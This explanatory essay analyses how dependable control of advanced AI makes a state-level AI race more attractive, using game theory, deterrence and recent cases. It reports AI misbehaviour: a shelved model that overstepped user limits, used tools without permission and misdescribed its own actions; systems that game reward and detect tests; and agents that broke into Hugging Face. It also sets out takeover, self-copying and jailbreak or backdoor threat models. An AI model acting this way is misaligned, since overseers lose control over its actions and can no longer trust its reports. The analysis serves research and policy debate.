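# How Reliable Control of AI Raises the Stakes of an AI Race

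## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be the first to build artificial intelligence that matches or far surpasses human ability. People who study such races, most of them with the United States and China in mind, have two large worries. One is that a rival may build it first and use it to dominate everyone else. The other is that humans may lose control of the AI, in which case it matters little who built it.

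Better control of advanced AI gives rivals a stronger reason to race to build it. If an AI dependably does what its owner wants, the owner can use it to gain power, so whoever builds it first may gain a lasting lead. Winning the race is worth much less if the AI might escape control, because the winner may gain nothing and both sides may face ruin.

In a hypothetical race, two rival states are each about a year from finishing an AI far more capable than any person, and each knows roughly how far along the other is. If engineers in both states report that the system will almost certainly follow orders, the remaining question is whose orders it will follow. A government that finishes six months late may spend the following decades living on terms its rival sets. If the engineers instead put the chance of keeping the system under control at one in two, finishing first is as likely to bring disaster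 for everyone, including the winner, as it is to bring supremacy. Each government then has a reason to hope that both projects stop.

The argument is about states' incentives to race. A state that can rely on its AI has escaped the worst outcome, so a more intense race might still be less deadly. Doubt about control can speed up a race as well as slow it, since a government may hurry because it fears what a careless rival will build.

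### Obedience, control and advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) far exceeds people in nearly all of it. The gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They also argue that ASI could follow quickly on AGI, because an AI that can do AI research helps build a better AI, which does the research better still. Whether that loop would run fast is an open question, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. It is also uncertain when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many now expect AGI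 within a decade, and a few writers hold that it has already arrived.

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whatever the operator's aims are. The wording follows Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, who compares such an AI to a human assistant doing their best. An assistant who buys apples, believing the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned. Alignment in this sense depends on motive, so more knowledge or skill makes the assistant better but not more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to "try", and he finds "what the operator wants" even more troublesome.

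The definition doesn't require the operator's wishes to be decent. Suppose a president orders an AI to help him cancel an election. An intent-aligned AI tries to do it, perhaps after checking that he means it. An AI with good values of its own would refuse, much as a soldier may refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same comparison in *The Manhattan Trap* when they argue that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Many people would call the AI that refuses better aligned, in a looser sense of the word, but a government in a race would find the AI that complies more useful.

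Controllability is how dependably an AI does what its owner instructs and stays within the limits the owner sets. Intent alignment is one way to achieve it. Another is confinement. Christiano mentions that an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's can do little harm if it is locked in a secure enough box. An AI can also be intent-aligned without being controllable, if it tries to comply but keeps misreading its orders. The race argument depends on controllability because a state needs to know that the AI will carry out its orders.

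Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI that acts against their wishes. The maker of a chatbot that gives bad advice can retrain it or take it offline. Rendall and colleagues argue that the makers of a superintelligence might not have that option, because a shutdown would thwart almost any goal it had and it could copy itself across the internet beforehand. It could do harm without ill will, and they quote Stephen Hawking's remark about the builder of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. People disagree about how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on it. They argue that a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers would, once out of control, threaten the state that built it along with all the others.

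A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead sufficient for complete world domination. Katzke and Futerman use "decisive military advantage" to mean much the same thing. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 discussed a machine better than people at designing still better machines. Bostrom distinguished the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so, but Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it. For example, a plague that kills 99% of humanity could be useful to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. By this definition, the same obedient AI could give one owner a decisive advantage but not another.

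### Payoffs, best responses and two dilemmas

Each rival's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such strategic decisions. It uses a number, called a payoff, to represent how much a player values an outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how payoffs lead to choices with the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart.

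The two friends, Ann and Ben, each value meeting at their own favourite shop at 3, meeting at the other's favourite at 2, and sitting alone at their own favourite at 1. If Ben goes to his favourite, Ann gets 2 by joining him and 1 by going to hers. Joining him is therefore her best response, the choice that gives her the most value given what he does. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by switching alone. Ann and Ben have two stable outcomes, one at each shop. Game theory identifies both but does not predict which shop the friends will end up in.

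Two bakeries on the same street can face a prisoner's dilemma. Both owners would like to close on Sundays. If both close, neither loses customers to the other and both get a day off, which is worth 3 to each. If only one opens, it gets all the customers, worth 4, and the other gets 0. If both open, they split the few Sunday customers, worth 1 to each. Each owner does better by opening whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both open and get 1 each instead of 3. In an AI race of this type, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

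In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race. Two guests who have talked about coming to a party in costume face the same kind of choice. Each would enjoy dressing up if the other does too but would hate to be the only one, so each wears a costume if they expect the other to and ordinary clothes if they don't. Mutual restraint and a race are likewise both stable, and which one comes about depends on what each side believes about the other.

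Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and they attach illustrative numbers to it.

| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma (the bakeries) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

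(Their printed grid fits their definition only if the column player's payoff comes first, the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a state needs little trust in its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is therefore worth more when q is greater than 1/9.

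The result depends heavily on the payoffs of 10 and 2. Katzke and Futerman rank mutual restraint so far above a lone victory because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of liberal democracy at home. Someone who thinks AI can be kept under control and war is unlikely might rank a lone victory above mutual restraint, which would turn the trust dilemma back into the bakeries' problem.

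### Three quantities: c, W and C

The control probability, c, is the chance that the finished AI stays under its builder's control. Katzke and Futerman give a worked example in which the United States puts its own c at 90%. Roussel and colleagues, who model whether a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, use 85% for a state that races and 100% for one that pauses to maximise safety.

The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to finish first than second if the AI stays under control. It runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all). Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and of a safe loss at 1 − W. If W is 0.7, the loser gets 0.3, for instance because it shares in some of the benefits of the winner's AI.

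The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad losing control is relative to the value of a safe win. If C is 5, losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues let C rise above 1 because civilisational collapse or extinction could harm a state far more than any victory would benefit it. They also treat C as a public cost, which falls on both the builder and its rival.

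W matters only if the AI obeys, and C matters only if it does not. The closer c is to 1, the more weight a government should give to W and the less to C.

### Where the argument comes from

In early models of an AI race, the harm the race would cause was unsafe AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams that skimp on safety to get ahead of one another. On that view alone, a reliable method of control would remove most of the danger of racing.

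Later writers added that reliable control would not end the contest over power. Some pointed out that an AI that always tries to do what its operators want concentrates power in their hands. Katzke and Futerman describe three barriers to a state's victory: the race may provoke a war, the AI may escape control, and even if neither happens, the few people in command of the AI would gain a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so competition for influence may end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. Advocates of racing hold a similar view of the power at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over those without it, and he concluded that the United States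 must stay ahead.

This point applies to the best-known proposal for a halt, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, made in October 2025. The proposal called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. If scientists reached that consensus, the fear of catastrophe that now gives both superpowers a reason to hold back would fade, but being first would still be valuable.

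### Late 2026

American leaders talk about AI as a race. In September 2026, while playing down calls for an AI slowdown, President Donald Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A month earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The evidence that China is racing for superintelligence is weaker. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment, but that is a company's plan. Rendall and colleagues find that the Chinese state does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that much of the American lobbying on the subject comes from the technology industry, which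 has a commercial interest in the idea of a race, and that the US government has loosened export controls on advanced chips.

Frontier models are still some way from dependable. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them in order to get reward, the signal that training uses as a stand-in for what people want. The evidence includes an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, on how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Frontier systems can also frequently tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behaviour in response. That makes c hard to estimate, because the obvious way for a government to find out whether an AI will obey is to test it first.

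## How dependable obedience makes an AI usable

A government that has tested an AI and liked the results still has to decide how much to entrust to it. Suppose a defence ministry wants an AI to protect the national electricity grid from hackers, and the AI is better at this than any team of people. Even then, the ministry needs to know how the AI will behave when nobody has time to check it.

### What an owner needs

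The AI has to follow instructions. If the ministry orders it to keep hospitals supplied with power no matter what else loses it, the AI must do so at every one of perhaps hundreds of steps, and small error rates add up. If mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time.

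Instructions also change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its owner's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match when the owner's goals change. An AI with only static alignment might fight the hackers as ordered and then keep fighting after the ministry had signed a ceasefire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the owner of such an AI can't reliably carry out a plan that takes many steps.

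The AI must stay within the scope its owner has authorised. A capable defender might work out that the quickest way to stop the hackers is to break into the neutral country's telephone company that carries their traffic. Doing so would protect the grid but cause a diplomatic crisis for the ministry. If the AI also failed to report the break-in, the ministry would first hear of it from the neutral country's ambassador.

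An AI defending a power grid has to handle malicious software, so training it to decline requests about such software could lead it to stop work in the middle of an attack. A ministry could then fall back on its human engineers only if it had kept them. Even a rare refusal is dangerous if an enemy finds out what triggers it.

The ministry knows about these points only from trials, so the AI has to behave the same way in action as it did in tests. But a real attack may not resemble any of the rehearsals, and a perfect record means little if the AI can recognise a rehearsal, as some current models can.

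Finally, a rival must not be able to turn the AI against its owner. It could try a jailbreak, an input crafted to make an AI ignore its rules, perhaps hidden in a message that the AI reads. It could plant a backdoor during training, so that a secret signal later changes what the AI does. Or it could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe security breaches, and that anyone holding stolen weights is in effect in the designer's position and can retrain the model to serve new ends. Theft gives the rival a working AI but leaves the original owner with one too. A jailbreak or a backdoor is worse for the owner, because the AI defending it may let the rival in.

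These requirements conflict. An AI that never refuses its owner will also obey a thief who has the owner's credentials. If the AI instead stops to ask whenever it reaches the edge of its permission, it will take up time the ministry wanted to save. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can then also repurpose it. The ministry needs an AI that obeys the right people and can tell who they are.

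### What obedience adds to capability

An AI that falls short on some of these points can still be useful as an adviser, since a person can check its suggestions before acting on them. But the owner's gain is limited by the number of people available to check. Suppose a state runs 100,000 AI workers, each of which finishes ten tasks a day. If every task needs six minutes of human review, the state needs 12,500 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the AIs are dependable enough for reviewers to look at only one task in a hundred, it needs 125. The AIs are equally clever in both cases, but dependable ones let the state delegate work on a scale it could never staff.

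Obedience also frees the owner from needing other people's cooperation. Rulers depend on soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers, any of whom may refuse orders. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A commander with forces made up of intent-aligned AIs would not have faced that refusal. Governments have also had to fight wars abroad with people who could desert, mutiny or vote them out, and intent-aligned AIs would do none of these things.

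Both effects depend on the state's control of the AI. A state that could not trust its AI, however brilliant, would still need the reviewers, and it would need the soldiers at least to guard the AI. An obedient AI would add to a state's power, but whether that gave it a decisive strategic advantage would depend on what rivals could do in the meantime.

### Aschenbrenner on the binding constraint

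In 2023, a year before he wrote that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance, Aschenbrenner addressed *Want to win the AGI race?* to readers who were eager to beat China and impatient with safety. He told them that the most likely obstacle to deploying their AGI might be aligning it. A company may have a finished system and the computers to run it, and still be unable to use it.

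Of his two reasons, he dwelt on public reaction. He asked whether anyone really expected to be allowed to deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. In February 2020, he recalled, society hardly seemed to notice covid, and a few weeks later the United States was in lockdown. He expected a similarly sudden shift as AGI approached, with pressure from journalists, employees, company boards and the national security establishment. The method of alignment would have to be clear enough for a broad consensus that it worked, so a company's private belief that its system was safe would not be enough. Nor would "probably not" be an acceptable answer to whether the AI might go haywire.

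His other reason concerns supervision. The alignment techniques of the time relied on people judging what an AI had done. When a plan or 100,000 lines of code is too complicated for people to understand, they can't detect bad behaviour in it, and so can't prevent it. He thought this applied to ordinary commercial uses as well, since a company could hardly deploy a model across the economy without some assurance that it would not break the law.

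When the competitors are states, the argument from public reaction is weaker than the argument from supervision. A company needs customers and regulators to accept its product, but a government could run an AI in a secret military programme without asking anybody. Aschenbrenner conceded that the public response might be ineffectual, though he thought alignment would be enormously valuable even if it were a barrier in only half of possible futures. Companies have since released many models with imperfect alignment, so doubts about alignment have not stopped deployment at the level of ability reached so far. The problem of supervision is harder to escape, because secrecy does not help a general understand what his AI is proposing.

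If Aschenbrenner is right, alignment research also helps win the AI race. He welcomed this because it meant that people who wanted speed and people who wanted safety should fund the same work. It also means that a breakthrough in alignment would remove one of the main things holding a competitor back. In a footnote, he wondered whether alignment techniques might become trade secrets for this reason.

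### Alignment and misuse

The philosopher Simon Friederich considered what this obedience would mean for people who don't control the AI. In a 2023 argument that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take up, he reasons from the definition of intent alignment alone that an AGI's obedience would give its operators great power, because the AGI would be far more intelligent than any person. A small group with a near-monopoly on such systems might have more power than any present technology provides, including nuclear weapons.

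Friederich worries about aligned AI even if its first operators mean well. They may use it to fight poverty and disease, but power may change them, and in time other operators will replace them. Legal limits on a leader's use of the AI would help less than they do now, because an AI aligned with the leader would not resist if he ignored them, and anyone who tried to stop him would face someone much stronger. The danger from a misaligned AI may be worst during the transition and fade once people learn how to align such systems, but the danger from an aligned one lasts as long as the AI exists. Friederich therefore suggests that democracies aim for AI that nobody in particular commands, rather like a constitutional court. This is hard to do in a race, because governments would have to give up the obedience that makes the AI useful against a rival.

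Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both the danger that a misaligned AGI seizes control from humanity and the danger that an aligned one lets some people subjugate the rest. They observe that intentional misuse seems to require alignment, because a would-be dictator can't use an AI to carry out his plans if it doesn't follow his goals. They are concerned with catastrophe, but their reasoning applies to any deliberate use, including what a government would call self-defence.

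They consider several ways to deny that alignment leads to misuse. One is to align the AI with everybody, so that it serves the interests of all who matter morally and there is no one outside the group for it to harm. They accept that this defeats Friederich's argument by definition. In practice, however, the methods that make an AI serve everybody can also make it serve only some people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, whoever those people are. The developers of a related method, in which a model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that making it easier to train AI to behave as its creators intend also makes it easier to train harmful systems.

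Another reply is that companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that users keep finding ways round these refusals, and that a tiny amount of further training can undo them. An AGI might resist misuse better if doing so were one of its own goals. But they doubt that many buyers would want an assistant that deliberately resists their requests, and they think designers may leave the resistance incomplete.

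Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to be a dependable tool for someone who wanted to. They consider this possible and recommend research towards it. They also consider it possible that an AI could be obedient enough to carry out one person's catastrophic orders and still be liable to escape. Their overall conclusion is that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They call this conclusion necessarily speculative, and it rests on a handful of techniques.

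Some writers question the other half of the dilemma. They argue that a misaligned AI might not seek power at all, because extreme power may serve its goals no better than moderate power, or because its behaviour may come from a jumble of learned habits rather than a single aim. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that power is useful for many goals and that an AI able to plan would notice this, but they grant that some misaligned systems may be less dangerous than others. This matters to a government in a race, because if its AI disobeyed without trying to take over, the government would mostly have lost money.

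### A more capable model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, internal tests had found the model better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission and turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

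Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that it sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user. Both faults would trouble the defence ministry, and they came with a gain in skill.

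OpenAI also described a trade-off. Earlier models tended to stop before finishing a task, which the company calls "model laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. But the persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to overstep its limits. Digital Trends reports Jain as saying that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

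The case only partly supports the claim that a capable AI is hard to use without dependable obedience. OpenAI gave no figures in these accounts, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped. The company was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during the summer, and another public failure would have hurt it. A company can also decide not to sell a model to millions of strangers and still think its own staff could use it under close watch. A government that feared defeat might accept a model that OpenAI would not sell.

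### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

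Anthropic's reasons were partly about control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that using it for surveillance might gather more information on Americans than the user intended. He also argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was concerned with who had the final say. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

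Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which he formally imposed on 3 March.

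Two federal courts have since ruled, under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law firm Steptoe's commentary *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The court also held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent.

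Refusal in this dispute could come from the model or from the company. The model had refused some requests in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix that. The two limits, however, existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the department used the model. Claude might not have refused if an officer had broken the rules. But a state that buys its AI from a company has to rely on the company as well as the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

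The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, change or put conditions on access creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Seventeen former officials who have asked the court to reconsider disagree, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They say the ruling will discourage developers from building in safeguards and deprive the United States of access to advanced AI while it competes with China.

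The case is mixed evidence about what states want from an AI. The California court concluded that the government acted to make an example of a critic, and noted that officials were discussing collaboration on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, while calling the company a risk. A state that feared refusal above all would presumably not have discussed working with the company. At the appeal hearing in May, though, the judges took the worry about control seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That would be true of any company's model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

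On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

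### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He said that these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. A general who releases a contagious disease cannot order it to stop at a border or spare his own troops, so it badly fails the test of staying within scope.

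Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, but the case doesn't prove that states drop weapons they can't control, because he had other reasons. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, which makes them awkward on a battlefield. They are also cheap, so treating them as respectable weapons risked encouraging poorer countries to acquire them. Above all, the United States had a large nuclear arsenal to deter an attack, so it gave up little.

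The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Its scientists worked on smallpox and plague, both of which spread from person to person. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the work continued. Ken Alibek, who became one of the programme's leaders and later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its programme. They assumed the Americans had hidden their work better.

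The same lack of control therefore led the United States to stop but did not deter the Soviet Union. This may be partly because Soviet planners had in mind targets an ocean away and could hope that an epidemic there would die out before it reached them. Distance would not protect governments from an AI that had escaped control and could copy itself across the internet, so they might take the danger to themselves more seriously. But Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and a state that gave up superintelligence while its rival pressed ahead might have nothing comparable.

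## How a usable AI could become a lasting lead

A state loses little by giving up a weapon if its rival's version brings no lasting gain. Most technological leads have faded. The article *Decisive Economic Advantage*, from the American research organisation RAND, gives the examples of British machinery and American semiconductors, whose makers lost their dominance as other countries imitated them. People who expect AI to be different usually imagine a chain of events that starts with an obedient AI and ends with one state in charge.

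### The chain

Suppose a state builds an AI as good at research as its best scientists. It can run as many copies as its computers allow, so a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers might add 100,000 artificial ones within weeks. To do this, the state needs the computers, an AI that can do research rather than just pass exams about it, and copies that obey. The copies all have the same training, so if one is secretly unreliable, the others probably are too.

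The state then sets the copies to work on a better AI. Suppose the first new generation takes twelve months to build, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path six months behind. When the rival finishes its first generation, in month 18, the leader has just finished its second. Less than six months later, the leader has finished its sixth, and the rival is still working on its second. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only months could be decisive for this reason. The example assumes that improvements keep getting easier. If each generation took twice as long as the last, because the easy discoveries came first, the rival would never be more than one generation behind.

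Better research also has to become better weapons. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, but someone must still build factories to produce it and train an army to use it. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and adds that each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Robots could do some of the work, though robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI.

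A leader might also pull away without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how this could happen if economic growth keeps speeding up after AGI. Suppose two economies start at equal size. The leader's grows by 10% in its first year with AGI, then by 20%, 40% and 80%, and the follower's grows at the same rates a year later. The leader's economy is 10% larger after one year and 80% larger after four. If growth stayed at 10% a year, the lead would stay at 10%. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could widen the gap between nations as the Industrial Revolution did, and leaves the answer open.

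*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND report behind the article, models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In some of its thousands of simulations, which used widely varying assumptions, technology spread and the follower caught up. In others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without AI speeding up its own development. A lead can grow because a country that uses AI widely learns how to improve it and earns profits that pay for more computers. Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more from acting while the gap is small.

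Even a large lead is temporary if rivals can keep building AI. To make it last, the leader may have to sabotage rivals' AI projects and watch for new ones, and it must be willing to do so. Its AI must also stay obedient through every generation, though each generation helps build the next and may not pass on all its obedience.

### Three conditions for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions under which the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage. They assume both to test the case for racing, and don't argue that either will hold.

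One is that ASI brings a very rapid leap in military power. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep up by building their own systems. They would also see early where the leader's project was heading and could interfere with it. If AGI spread slowly through the economy, it might most help the country that used it best, which need not be the one that built it. Katzke and Futerman allow that a leader could pull away gradually, but they think it unlikely, because the benefits would cross borders and the countries falling behind would have plenty of warning.

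The other condition is that ASI can defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. As long as the weaker side can still strike back after an attack, the stronger side cannot dictate terms just by having a better army.

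An AI that leaps ahead in a week and can disable every nuclear missile on Earth meets both conditions, but it gives its builders no advantage if it ignores them. Control is therefore a third condition. Katzke and Futerman discuss loss of control as a danger of racing, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, treat control as a premise of the argument for racing. As they reconstruct it, the argument assumes that an actor gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its competitors do not. Sytsma's economic model also depends on control, because he assumes that countries can deploy AGI reliably and leaves out loss of control. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with such a lead could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy with itself at the top. If the ASI escaped the state's control, it might take the top place instead.

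### Why speed makes control harder

The rapid leap that creates the advantage also makes it harder to keep. Katzke and Futerman point out that a winning ASI would have to beat every other advanced AI of its time as well as existing armies. This probably requires extremely fast improvement, such as might occur if AI took over AI research. Methods that control one generation may fail on a far more capable one, and people would have little time to invent new ones. In the example where each generation takes half as long as the last, the fifth builds the sixth in about eleven days, so engineers would have only that long to find out whether they could trust the fifth before the sixth was finished.

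Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that advanced AI can do safety research too. In eleven days, 100,000 copies would do about 3,000 years of work. But the engineers could rely on that work only if the copies reported their results honestly, which is one of the things the engineers need to find out.

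A leader could also use some of its lead to slow down and work on safety. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state in a race would have much of a lead. They expect a rival that is clearly losing to consider an attack, so a race that stays peaceful is likely to be close.

### Whether nuclear weapons would protect the loser

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that an AI able to undermine nuclear deterrence could give a state unrivalled power to coerce others. Fearon thinks such an AI is unlikely. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even a country that used AI to become enormously rich could not safely overthrow North Korea's government without either a first strike that destroyed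 all of its nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

A first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, it would destroy them all only about 13% of the time, and on average two would survive. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can add decoys. It can also make choices at random, since an AI can't predict a coin toss without detailed information about the toss.

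An attacker might try to disable the defender's command system by hacking it. Fearon answers that the defender can cut the system off from outside networks and protect its radio messages with printed tables of random codes. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Russia already appears to be developing new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, partly because of American missile defences.

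Fearon accepts that these measures would not stop an AI that could control the minds of generals and presidents. But he thinks it is pointless to discuss policy if people can assume AI will have any power that physics allows. The only sensible response to such a machine would be to destroy the research everywhere. Nobody should race to build it, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

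In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) takes the threat to deterrence more seriously and notes that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons might knock out command systems unusually fast.

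Much depends on how quickly the defender can respond. Fearon expects states to answer each new threat with countermeasures, but says their speed would depend on politics and organisation. A state that has already isolated its networks and hidden its submarines well may be safe from almost anything its rival builds. A state that planned to take these steps over ten years would be exposed if its rival's advance took six months. Fast progress therefore makes nuclear deterrence easier to defeat, as well as making loss of control more likely.

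Fearon's argument also applies only to losers that have nuclear weapons. Most states have none, and he accepts that AI could help its owner take territory from them. A nuclear threat would also do little to stop a rival from growing richer, because few people would believe that a government would risk its cities over trade. A nuclear-armed loser might keep its borders and its government but have little influence abroad, which would put W somewhere between 0 and 1.

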